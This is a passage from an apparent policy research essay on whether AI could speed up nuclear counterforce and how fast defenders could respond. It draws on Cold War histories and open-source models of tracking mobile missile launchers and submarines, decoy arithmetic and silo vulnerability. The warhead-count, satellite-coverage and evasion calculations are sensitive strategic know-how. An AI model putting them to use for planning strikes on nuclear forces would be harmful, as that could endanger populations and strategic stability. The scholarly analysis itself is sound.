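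A lack of clever designs does not explain most of this delay. Robert Morse, the navy's assistant secretary for research, said in 1965 that American quieting involved "no real magic", just a long series of engineering steps that the Soviets could also take. The American submarine Gurnard was surprisingly noisy because of many small imperfections in contractors' parts that the shipyard had not checked well enough, not because of any particular design flaw. A better design from AI would not have made Gurnard quieter, though automated inspection might have caught some of the bad parts.

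The United States avoided a similar window by hunting its own submarines. In 1961 SOSUS tracked the George Washington, an early American SSBN, across the Atlantic. Designers then tried to make submarines quiet enough to evade SOSUS, and its operators reported unexpected noises, some of which came from worn machinery. The navy could therefore find weaknesses itself, without waiting for a spy to report that the Soviets could hear its submarines. This is a precedent for a defender running an attacker's kind of AI on images of its own launchers. The navy's approach worked partly because it had the best listening network in the world, an advantage a weaker defender would lack.

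### Mobile missiles and the hunt for them

The Soviet move to mobile missiles is harder to date because the threat grew gradually. Long (2018) writes in *Red Glare* that the arms agreements of the 1970s limited the number of weapons but not their quality, and that the United States then improved its missiles' accuracy and its ability to find hidden missiles. By 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had concluded that Washington was seeking enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without a war.

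The Soviet Union responded to accurate American warheads partly by developing mobile missiles. The SS-24 travelled by rail, and the SS-25, which entered service in 1985, travelled by road. Soviet leaders had recognised the danger by the time of Andropov's remark at the latest, so the response took at least four years and probably much longer.

The United States ordered a response at once. In July 1985 a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history that Long and Green cite, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force.

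One way to find mobile missiles was to intercept radio messages. A mobile launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which may use radios. Anyone who intercepts their messages for long enough can learn which roads and sites the convoy uses. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of SS-24 trains in the 1980s. The evidence is thin because censors removed the two pages on mobile missiles from the National Security Agency's history.

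New hardware took much longer. The United States began work on a stealthy drone to follow launchers in real time, then cancelled it when the Cold War ended. It cancelled a smaller successor, DarkStar, in 1998. The RQ-170, which Long and Green regard as a descendant of both, became public in 2009, 24 years after the directive. If the reports about the SS-24 are right, getting more out of intercepted signals produced results within a few years, while a new aircraft took decades. That fits the distinction between hidden software and visible hardware, but the comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, because the drone programmes lost their funding when the Soviet threat receded.

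The best-known attempt to find mobile launchers was the American air search for Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. By James Acton's count, which Long and Green quote, aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Scud launchers without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Many analysts have treated this as proof that mobile missiles are safe.

Long and Green think the comparison is misleading. The United States had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places before the war, but it had watched Soviet missiles for years. The aircraft carried conventional weapons, which, unlike nuclear warheads, need a precise target. The pilots took few risks to find missiles that could not reach the United States. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide. Iraq apparently sent orders to the launchers by landline and courier, which left American listeners very little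 to intercept.

Most of these objections are convincing, but the one about communications also supports the case for hiding. Iraq's method needed almost no new technology and was in use during the hunt, so the Americans had no chance to exploit a delay in developing it. Long and Green reply that a nuclear power would be reluctant to copy Iraq, because couriers are slow and an attack could cut the landlines. These are real drawbacks, but a defender that cares more about retaliating at all than about retaliating quickly might accept them, particularly if it believed its radios were revealing its forces' locations.

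### Missile defence, decoys and multiple warheads

In the early contest over missile defence, the Soviet Union was the attacker and the United States the defender, because the Soviets were building interceptors. The recognition lag was close to zero. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* dates the first American studies of countermeasures to the early 1950s and the Air Force's first formal programme to 1958. In 1961 new intelligence estimates of Soviet missile defence led the Air Force to speed up its work. At about that time, according to Long, the Soviets first intercepted an intermediate-range missile in a test.

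The Titan II force had simple decoys by mid-1965, about four years after the new estimates. The first Minuteman II missiles received dispensers for chaff (material that confuses radar) in 1967 and 1968. The Soviets had begun deploying a defence around Moscow by the mid-1960s so, judging by these dates alone, the window was short or never opened.

But the navy's first penetration aids for its Polaris missiles took nearly three years to deliver and could not counter Galosh, Moscow's missile defense system. The chaff and jammers were set for the wrong frequencies, and the decoys were too small for Galosh's low-frequency radars to detect. An AI that designed decoys much faster would have made the same mistake if it lacked data on those radars' frequencies.

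Testing was slow too. According to one account that CSIS cites, chaff took the United States almost a decade and required elaborate trials with expensive radars. In some trials, the Minuteman chaff did not fully hide the warhead. The Air Force bought only 150 of the first dispensers, partly because it doubted their effectiveness and partly because the Vietnam War limited its budget.

By then its engineers preferred MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. An influential Pentagon study of 1965 recommended MIRVs, with chaff and other aids in a supporting role. A convincing decoy weighed nearly as much as a warhead, so it made sense to carry another warhead instead. This also depended less on knowing how Soviet radars worked, because the defence could not safely ignore a real warhead. The first Minuteman III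 missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1970, nine years after the estimates of 1961. This countermeasure to missile defence also improved US counterforce, because it gave the United States more warheads to aim at Soviet silos.

The Soviet Union began work on its own penetration aids in 1958 and in 1961 tested three kinds against an experimental Soviet missile defence. The chief designer of that defence said that its operators could tell the inflatable decoys from the warhead, that a second device failed to open, and that new radar tactics defeated the jammer. The earliest date CSIS gives for a Soviet package entering service is 1972, 14 years after work began. Britain's Chevaline programme, which upgraded its Polaris missiles to get through the Moscow defences, ran from 1967 to 1982.

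These programmes could draw on large missile-defence efforts. Soviet engineers had their own interceptor system to test against, and the United States built radars in the Pacific to imitate Soviet ones. A smaller nuclear power might have neither. CSIS adds that an attacker can update the software that sorts warheads from decoys and make years of the defender's work useless without the defender knowing. AI would make such updates easier, but the defender's flight tests would still take months to arrange.

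### Russia's answer to the end of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002, as Russia had anticipated. In June 2000, President Putin warned that Russia might abandon other arms treaties if the United States left this one. In 2001, Long writes, Putin's defence minister threatened to revive three programmes that the Soviet Union had begun in the 1980s to get around American defences.

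Putin unveiled several new weapons in March 2018. One was Avangard, a glider that a large missile carries to very high speed and that can then manoeuvre within the atmosphere. The Russian government said the first Avangard regiment became operational in December 2019, 17 years after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, was still in testing in October 2025, 23 years after the withdrawal. That same month, Putin announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Western analysts first knew as Status-6.

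The basic ideas were much older. Long cites a 1983 US intelligence assessment suggesting that the Soviets might eventually build nuclear-powered cruise missiles to counter American defences, and a CIA account that Andropov had considered underwater missiles for the same purpose. Russia had the concepts decades before it had working weapons, so faster invention would have saved it little time.

Even so, 17 and 23 years are poor estimates of how fast Russia could respond to an emergency. Russia had more than 1,500 deployed strategic warheads in 2018, and Long describes American missile defences at that time as "very, very modest". Nothing suggests that a window of vulnerability opened while the new weapons were in development. Russian leaders were worried about a long competition. Some Soviet calculations from the 1980s suggested that Soviet retaliation might hit only 100 targets after an American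 first strike in the mid-1990s. A modestly effective missile defence could halve that number, and a very good one could cut it to fewer than ten. Russia started early on exotic weapons to guard against that future, and had no deadline for finishing them.

### Did tracking ever amount to a disarming capability?

Long and Green dispute the widespread belief that submarines and mobile missiles were practically impossible to target, arguing that American intelligence was much better than most scholars thought. They quote Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s and felt confident that the navy could do "something quite serious" to Soviet SSBNs at very short notice. But they explicitly take no position on whether a first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

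Scholars on the other side focus on the forces that would have survived. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* summarises the mainstream view, which it associates with Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, that mutual vulnerability produces a military stalemate and makes further competition pointless. The tracking record gives this view some support. The article reprinted by the Submarine Force Museum notes that Soviet SSBNs sometimes reached the Atlantic and Pacific undetected. In October 1986, while following a different Soviet boat, the American submarine Augusta reportedly collided with a Delta it had not noticed. Meeting the official goal for mobile missiles would still have left as many as half of them intact.

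Both sides can be right, because finding most of a force is different from finding all of it. The partial success that Long and Green document matters more for the timing of countermeasures than the mainstream view would suggest. The Soviet Union began responding before the United States could disarm it. Cote finds considerable evidence that Moscow took the threat to its bastions seriously, and protecting them tied up submarines that it could have used elsewhere. A defender can therefore devote substantial resources to countering a temporary vulnerability that no sensible attacker would ever exploit.

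Treaties also affected the competition. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the START arms-reduction talks of the 1980s and early 1990s to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. If so, arms control can weaken a defender's position even when its countermeasures keep up with the attacker's technology.

In a *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's later book about nuclear competition, Scott Sagan argues for giving more weight to organisational and bureaucratic forces when explaining why states build the weapons they do. If he is right, a navy or design bureau may have wanted some of the countermeasures above regardless of the threat, and the time between threat and deployment is partly a coincidence.

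### From these dates to AI

None of these histories cleanly divides a response into design, construction and testing, so we cannot use Amdahl's law to make a forecast from the dates. The Gurnard and the chaff trials suggest that inspection and testing took up much of the time. But engineers in the 1960s also had to use slow computers for much of the analysis that AI might now speed up, and nobody knows how many months faster analysis would have saved.

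The recognition lags in these cases are probably shorter than is typical, because historians can date a lag only when the defender eventually found out and somebody later disclosed it. If the Soviet Union never discovered a particular method of tracking its missiles, that method may still be secret and so missing from any list of cases.

Attackers also have some control over the lag. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that the rival can field a countermeasure. If AI made defenders much faster at producing countermeasures, attackers would therefore have more reason to conceal their capabilities. Defenders could then take longer to recognize a new capability, losing some of the time they saved in responding to it.

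The table counts response time from the earliest plausible date of recognition, except for the mobile missiles, where only the latest date is known.

| Threat and countermeasure | Threat appeared | Defender learned | In service | Recognition lag | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US submarine tracking; Soviet Delta class and bastions | 1962 | 1968 or later | 1973 | 6 years or more | 5 years or less |
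| US submarine tracking; quieter Soviet attack submarines | 1962 | 1968 or later | 1978 (Victor III), mid-1980s (Akula) | 6 years or more | Up to 10 years; up to about 17 |
| More accurate US missiles; Soviet SS-25 | 1970s | By 1981 | 1985 | Unclear | At least 4 years |
| Soviet missile defence; US decoys on Titan II | About 1961 | 1961 | 1965 | Almost none | 4 years |
| Soviet missile defence; US MIRVs | About 1961 | 1961 | 1970 | Almost none | 9 years |
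| US exit from the ABM Treaty; Avangard | 2002 | 2002, after warnings from 2000 | 2019 | None | 17 years |
| US exit from the ABM Treaty; Burevestnik and Poseidon | 2002 | 2002, after warnings from 2000 | Still in testing in October 2025 | None | More than 23 years |

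## Models of finding and hiding mobile missiles on land

The historical dates show how long whole responses took, but not which parts AI could have shortened. Models of the hunt for mobile launchers come closer to showing this, at least for the attacker, because they break the hunt into steps and give a time or a number for each. They also need little secret information, since anyone can estimate a truck's speed, a satellite's orbit or a missile's flight time.

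### The steps of a hunt

The attacker first has to detect something that might be a launcher. Camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that land areas have both about 30 percent of the time. Using a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases, they also found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time.

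The tracking models depend on radar because it works at night and through cloud. A radar satellite can take detailed pictures of stationary objects in one mode and detect moving vehicles in another. The second mode works because an object moving towards or away from the radar slightly changes the frequency of the echo. It can't detect a parked launcher, so the satellite has to switch modes when its target stops.

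The attacker then has to distinguish the launcher from other large trucks and follow it from one satellite's pass to the next. Finally, it has to strike before the launcher moves too far. According to Fetter and Sankaran, intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China.

AI would help most to identify targets and combine information from different sources, for example by matching a radar echo to an earlier photograph and an intercepted radio message. But software cannot put more satellites above the horizon, shorten the wait for the next one or make a missile fly faster. AI might eventually help engineers design cheaper satellites, though someone would still have to build and launch them.

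The attacker has to do all of this for every launcher at about the same time. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), a research proposal on tracking mobile missiles, points out that some launchers will be hidden when the attacker decides whether to strike. The attacker therefore has to track the whole force for days or weeks beforehand, in all weather.

The models below are of little use for assessing a defender that gets no warning, because tracking matters only once its launchers have dispersed. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack would catch them.

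### How far a launcher can drive

*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) models an American attack on the DF-31, a Chinese intercontinental missile carried by truck. It assumes that China has 20 of them and no effective early-warning system. An American submarine fires from 4,000 kilometres away, and its missile takes 14 minutes to arrive. Li chose assumptions to favour China, such as that the launchers are already moving when the submarine fires.

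If the United States knows where a launcher was at the moment of firing, it needs enough warheads to cover all the roads the launcher could reach in 14 minutes.

| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed per launcher, average Chinese road density | Warheads needed per launcher, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the number of warheads needed to destroy it, because the area it might be in grows with the square of the distance it can drive. Even so, Li concluded that driving alone would not save 20 launchers. At 80 warheads per launcher, the attack would take 1,600 warheads, and the United States then had 1,632 of a single type on its submarines.

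That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the two forces. At 16 per launcher, the roughly 970 warheads now on American submarines would run out after about 60 launchers. Fetter and Sankaran themselves estimate that destroying a launcher would take at least several and up to a dozen warheads if it is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or drive off them.

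Li's formula can also show how much faster image analysis would help the attacker. He assumed that the attacker, when it fires, knows the launcher's position. Suppose instead that analysts need 30 minutes (an invented figure) to find the launcher in an image and pass on its position. With 14 minutes of flight time added, a launcher averaging 40 km/h on average roads would have 44 minutes to get away, and the attacker would need nearly 80 warheads for it instead of 8. If AI cut the 30 minutes to one, the attacker would need about 9. Even faster analysis could save only one more warhead, because it would not shorten the flight.

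An attacker could get round this limit by sending new coordinates to a missile in flight. Fetter and Sankaran write that the United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an opponent might block the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also can't manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about 10 minutes after launch. To use late information, the attacker would need many new long-range missiles, and the histories of Sentinel and Sarmat suggest that such programmes can take a long time.

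### Watching without a break

Driving could not save such a small force once the United States had found it, so Li asked whether the United States could keep finding it. He proposed that China occasionally move its launchers in peacetime, in cloudy weather, and hide them in new places. He considered how this would work against a constellation of 21 radar satellites that the United States was then planning, each able to watch a given place for about 13 minutes at a time.

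A satellite would have less than a one in four chance of detecting the launcher on a road beside three-storey buildings, and almost no chance on a road lined with trees. Its radar also loses a vehicle that is moving across its line of sight, which happens briefly at almost every turn. If the launcher turns at a busy junction, the radar then detects several vehicles and cannot distinguish the launcher from the others.

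Better software might solve the junction problem, for instance by recognising the launcher from its length and acceleration when it reappears, but it wouldn't help with the trees.

Li also calculated how many satellites the United States would need if China covered its launchers with a simple flat-sided box that reflected less radar back to the satellites. Cutting the reflection by 80 percent would raise the number from 21 to 50, and cutting it by 98 percent would raise it to 200. Cutting it by a factor of a thousand, the theoretical limit, would raise it to 2,139. These figures assume the radar's quality stays the same, so a more powerful radar would reduce them.

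*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT thesis, combines these steps in a set of linked models. He designed satellite constellations and ran many random simulations to see how often each would detect launchers. Other models tracked the attacker's uncertainty about the launchers' locations and planned a nuclear strike to cover the areas where they might still be. He tested this against a nuclear force comparable to the attacker's and against a weaker one. Tracking needed 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it.

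Much of the difficulty comes from gaps in satellite coverage. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can hide when one is overhead and drive during the gaps. The Stanton Foundation proposal estimates that gaps of tens of minutes would let launchers move tens of kilometres without risk of detection. At 40 km/h, a launcher could be up to 13 kilometres away after one 20-minute gap, and on Li's figures the attacker would need about 17 warheads to cover the roads within that distance. After three such gaps with no sighting in between, the attacker would need about 150. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, criticises earlier work for assuming that crews would operate their launchers badly. He argues that simple changes in operating habits are enough to protect mobile missiles today, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

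The weak point in this argument is the hiding place. A launcher that has to end every move in a large tunnel or shed can only hide in the suitable ones within reach. If there are ten and the attacker has mapped them all, it can target those ten sites and ignore the roads. The United States had not done this kind of mapping before the Scud hunt. AI is well suited to it because the sites don't move and the attacker may have years of stored images to search.

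### Will cheap satellites change the answer?

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, and they expect the attacker's position to keep improving. They recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal. Townsend (2021), a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, goes further in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, expecting that sensors will soon be able to observe military forces in near real time, anywhere and in any conditions.

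The Stanton proposal argues that Lieber and Press overestimate what satellites can do because they underrate the effect of regular gaps in coverage. It says that even the 21-satellite constellation in the existing literature had significant gaps. This is a fair objection to small constellations, but it would weaken if constellations grew.

Radar satellites used to be too expensive for watching mobile missiles continuously. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study, which estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. Under the most optimistic assumptions, they could have watched fairly fast vehicles in a given area 40 to 67 percent of the time. Taking detailed radar pictures of an area 75 percent of the time would have required 88 satellites, or 300 for the finest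 detail, at about $1 billion for each extra satellite.

Commercial radar satellites are now much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that such a satellite covers only about a hundredth of the area that a large one would. Matching the coverage rate of the 21 large satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones and cost roughly $10 billion to $21 billion before launch. That would still save money, but far less than one would expect from the unit price. Equal coverage also would not guarantee that the small radars could detect a slow launcher with a weak reflection.

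Constellations of thousands of satellites already exist: SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 working communication satellites in April 2024. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. MacDonald's cost estimate of a few hundred billion dollars may therefore become outdated well before his argument about countermeasures. A large constellation would also close the gaps in coverage that launchers now use to move, so the defender would depend more on roofs, trees and decoys.

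The defender would see such a constellation being deployed, as in the visible-hardware example, but the attacker could secretly keep improving the software that analyzes its images long after the last launch.

### A decoy calculation

Suppose a defender has 100 launchers and 400 decoys (invented numbers), and the attacker has found all 500 objects but can't tell which are real. At two warheads per target, the attacker needs 1,000 warheads. If AI lets it reject 80 percent of the decoys, 180 targets remain (100 launchers and 80 decoys), and it needs 360 warheads.

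Recognition software can also wrongly reject real launchers. If it rejects 2 percent of the 100 real launchers, the attacker leaves an average of two off its target list, and those survive even if every warhead works perfectly. If the mistakes are independent, the software has about a 13 percent chance of missing none. Raising that chance to 90 percent would require it to reject only about one real launcher in a thousand.

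An attacker can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. For example, it might set the software to reject an object only when the evidence is very strong. If the software then missed only one launcher in a thousand but rejected only half of the decoys, the attacker would need 600 warheads. AI would still save it 400 warheads, compared with 640 in the first calculation.

The defender can respond by either building more decoys or making real launchers look like something harmless. Building decoys is the more expensive option, because if the software rejects 80 percent of them, the defender would need 2,000, five times as many as before, to push the attacker's requirement back up to 1,000 warheads. If disguising launchers raised the share that the software rejects from 2 to 10 percent, ten would survive instead of two, without any extra decoys.

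The Soviet Union tried the second approach in the 1980s. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it had a programme to develop a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry from the outside and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads.

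Ordinary traffic helps the defender hide its mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that software that mistook only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. Attacking 100 launchers and all the false targets with two warheads each would take more than 20,000 warheads, which no country has.

A competent attacker, however, would look at each vehicle more than once. If a second look had the same error rate as the first and its mistakes were independent, the 100 false targets per launcher would fall to 0.01. In practice, a lorry that resembles a launcher on Monday will probably still resemble one on Tuesday, so a second look would help less than this calculation suggests. Different evidence, such as whether the vehicle visits a missile base, would help more than a second look. Information fusion, which combines such evidence,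 could therefore give the attacker a large advantage, but a defender could take much of it away by running its dummies and real launchers through the same bases and routines.

The attacker's hardest problem may be preparing for wartime conditions it cannot observe in advance. Fetter and Sankaran note that a defender may hold back some countermeasures from peacetime exercises, so the attacker cannot train its software on them. They also describe a US Air Force test in which target-recognition software was far less accurate than its own estimates indicated. A leader told that the software had missed only 2 percent of launchers would therefore need to know how that figure was obtained.

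### How soon the defender could respond

The models include little about how quickly a defender could deploy countermeasures. The times below are rough judgements, based on what each measure requires, for a state that already has mobile launchers.

**Camouflage nets** could reach a whole missile force within months, and many are already in place. Li mentions that two decades ago Chinese launchers were using nets that distort infrared signals. AI might improve a net's pattern or test it against recognition software in a few days, compared with weeks for trials. But sewing the nets, delivering them and practising with them would take about as long as before.

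**Decoys** vary more in how long they take to build. A dummy that fools a camera might take a few months to produce in quantity, while one that also matches a launcher's heat, radar echo and radio traffic could take years. Factories would still have to make the physical dummies, but AI would shorten the work on decoys more than any other work on the list, particularly for radio. Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could produce false transmissions that listeners would struggle to tell from real ones, and that a defender could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

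**Tunnels** take years to build, and AI would save little of that time. The attacker can also use satellites to watch the excavation and map the tunnels, so a defender may need many more entrances than launchers.

**Faster movement** can mean a new schedule or a new vehicle. Within days or weeks, crews could start moving launchers more often, or only during gaps in satellite coverage. AI would be good at planning such movements, but the defender also needs to know where the satellites are. Li doubted in 2007 that China could predict their positions reliably enough for the most demanding evasion, but expected China's space tracking to improve. A launcher that could drive at 90 km/h would probably take years to develop, and although its speed would make it harder to hit, it would also make it easier for moving-target radar to detect.

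**Interference with satellites** could begin within minutes if the defender already had jammers in place. A defender starting from nothing might need a year or two for jammers and longer for weapons that destroy satellites. AI could speed up the design of jamming signals and the search for flaws in the satellites' software, though the attacker could also use AI to fix those flaws. According to the Stanton Foundation proposal, blinding the radar may defeat the whole tracking system, because nothing else covers wide areas at night and through cloud.

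It is less clear whether jamming could blind a large constellation. Burdette (2025), writing about American satellites in a war over Taiwan, says the conventional wisdom is that the side attacking the satellites has the advantage. Fetter and Sankaran argue that large constellations in low orbit would be resilient because their owner could replace losses quickly. Unlike netting, jamming that starts during a crisis may also lead the attacker to think the defender is about to launch.

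Most of the quick measures on this list therefore depend more on preparation and training than on invention, and a defender could take them without AI as good as the attacker's.

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together. Li's and MacDonald's models capture part of this by letting the defender respond to a given satellite constellation, but they do not simulate years of alternating moves.

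### Technical safety and the defender's confidence

Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable defender should be able to counter persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception. They consider it unclear whether its leaders would trust these measures enough not to build more nuclear weapons as well. Li feared a similar reaction from China, which kept its warheads separate from its mobile missiles, reducing the risk of accidents and theft. If Beijing believed American claims to track the missiles, even false ones, he thought it might mount the warheads on them permanently.

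The same technologies could also reassure the defender. Fetter and Sankaran argue that replacing a few large satellites with many small ones would make attack warning, navigation and communication with nuclear forces much harder to disrupt. Early warning is especially valuable for mobile launchers because it gives crews in garrison a chance to leave before the warheads arrive. However, building such a constellation would take years, and a small nuclear power might have neither the rockets nor the money.

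### Silos

Attackers already know where silos are, so the main difficulty is destroying them, not finding them. Lieber and Press put a submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo at about 90 percent, while Inside Science reported 80 percent from Lieber's work before publication. The difference matters less when the attacker aims two warheads at each silo. If the two succeed or fail independently, about four of 100 silos survive at 80 percent and about one survives at 90 percent.

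Extra concrete does little to protect a silo from a warhead that lands close enough, so adding silos is now more useful than hardening them. China has assigned missiles of the DF-31 class to silo fields as well as to trucks. Each new silo forces the attacker to use one or two more warheads, even if the silo is empty, as long as the attacker can't tell. AI might help the attacker identify empty silos by tracking which ones receive missiles and maintenance crews. It would do much less to help the defender build silos faster.

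## Technical assessments of finding and hiding missile submarines

Satellites can photograph a ballistic missile submarine in port or on the surface. Once it dives, an attacker has to rely mainly on sound, in a sea that is noisy, uneven and enormous. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Tom Stefanick, 2025) and *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Eli Sanchez, 2026) both conclude that AI and new sensors are unlikely to change this for decades. Other analysts expect the oceans to become "transparent", so that submarines could no longer count on hiding in them.

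### Why submarines are hard to hear

Depth, temperature and the seabed all affect how far sound carries underwater. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, cites measurements near Hainan, the island where China bases most of its SSBNs. A small change of direction there could alter how much sound was lost by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian SSBNs patrol, increased shipping recently raised the noise about tenfold within a decade. Stefanick writes that such variations can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work on making submarines quieter have.

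Chinese naval researchers have estimated how far away American sonar could detect a submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap in Japan's southern island chain. A large seabed array would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres but a slow one at only 5 to 63. An array towed behind a ship would detect the slow one at 1 to 6 kilometres. Slowing down can therefore make a submarine much harder to find.

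Even when the sound arrives, software has to distinguish it from noise, and it may make millions of these decisions an hour. If it wrongly reports a contact once in every 100,000 decisions, a million decisions an hour produce ten false contacts. Operators can require stronger evidence, but then they miss more quiet submarines. The attacker also has to link contacts into tracks, and Stefanick notes that tracking software can fail even with unlimited computing power if false contacts are too dense. Missing information causes this failure, and it is a firmer limit than NP-hardness.

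### What each sensor measures

**Passive sonar** listens for the submarine's own noise. It gives the direction of a sound but usually not the distance, so a submarine following another has to manoeuvre to locate it, which requires being faster than the target while staying quiet. American submarines could do this against Soviet ones in the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

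**Active sonar** sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives it time to evade. Multistatic sonar puts the transmitter and receivers in different places, so the submarine can hear the transmitter but the silent receivers stay hidden. This suits a defender guarding its own waters, who doesn't mind revealing the transmitters.

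**Magnetic sensors** detect how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, at a range of about a kilometre. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive would therefore have only slightly more than twice the range, Coy (2025) calculates in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT bachelor's thesis. Quantum magnetometers use quantum effects to measure weak fields more precisely, and some proponents claim that they could detect an SSBN 6 kilometres away. By the cube law, that would take about 216 times the sensitivity of a sensor that reaches one kilometre. Such a sensor would also pick up more natural variation in the field, and Stefanick adds that decoys would fool it easily.

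**Satellite radar** cannot penetrate far into seawater, but it can measure the surface, where a submarine's wake may cause slight disturbances. American and Soviet scientists studied this method intensively from the 1970s. The disturbances weaken if the submarine moves slowly at depth, and wind hides them. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar could reliably detect an SSBN on a normal patrol without many false alarms. Radar might work better against an attack submarine hunting SSBNs at high speed in shallow water, which would help the defender.

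**Lidar** measures reflections of laser pulses fired into the water. The pulses are blocked by clouds, which cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait on average. A satellite in low orbit moves about 7,000 metres a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times. Any other object of that size would produce a false contact.

**Underwater drones** can carry some of these sensors, but they run short of energy. Chinese researchers calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9 km/h but only 560 at 19 km/h. Drones would therefore have to follow an SSBN in relays, without knowing where it would go next. Stefanick estimates that if each drone could signal to another 10 kilometres away, about 100,000 would have to be waiting across a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres. Doubling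 the signalling range would cut that to 25,000, but the louder signals required would be easier for the SSBN to hear.

Sanchez asks whether emerging technologies could expose ballistic missile submarines to a disarming strike. He examines quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, an improvement he calls "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Stefanick's account of the software is consistent with this. Neural networks can classify sounds better than older programs when they have enough training data, but they still do worse as the signal gets fainter relative to the noise. Both studies are unclassified, so they can't rule out a secret breakthrough.

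### Searching three million square kilometres

Stefanick uses an example to show how much detection would have to improve. Five Russian or Chinese SSBNs each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres, for a total of 3 million. The United States knows the boundaries of these areas and sends two attack submarines into each. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects anything within 10 kilometres on either side, so a pair sweeps 400 square kilometres an hour and would cover its area in about 63 days.

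If the SSBNs kept still, that would be enough to find them all. But they move, and may enter water that the searchers have already covered. The chance of finding any one of them by time *t* is then

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the 63 days. It takes about 180 days to reach 95 percent for each SSBN, and even then the chance of having found all five is only 77 percent. After 60 days it is about 10 percent.

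By the same formula, the 180 days would fall to about 90 if AI improved processing enough to double the detection range. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all five within a week, the attacker would have to search about 35 times as fast as in Stefanick's example. It would also have to keep track of the first SSBN while looking for the fifth.

A navy with only one SSBN at sea is more vulnerable. In this model, two searchers that knew its patrol area would have about a 60 percent chance of finding it within 60 days. A small submarine force therefore depends more on a large or unknown patrol area.

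Most of Stefanick's assumptions favour the attacker. His searchers never miss a submarine within range, get no false alarms and meet no resistance. But his example leaves out the attacker's best option, which is to wait near a port and follow each SSBN as it leaves. The attacker then doesn't need to search, and a modest improvement in sonar could matter much more than it would in a search if it let the follower stay in contact from slightly farther away. Following every SSBN would take a large share of the American attack submarine fleet, which shrank from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 by 2022. The fleet would also have many other tasks in a war over Taiwan.

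### Three fleets in different waters

American SSBNs patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, largely without escorts. Stefanick considers them essentially invulnerable at sea now and probably for at least another 20 years.

Russian and Chinese SSBNs stay closer to home because they are easier to detect and have to pass American allies to reach the open ocean. Russia probably keeps its submarines in the Barents and Kara Seas in the north and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China's likely patrol areas include the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. China's newer JL-3 missile, with a range of up to about 10,000 kilometres, can reach much of the western United States from Chinese coastal waters.

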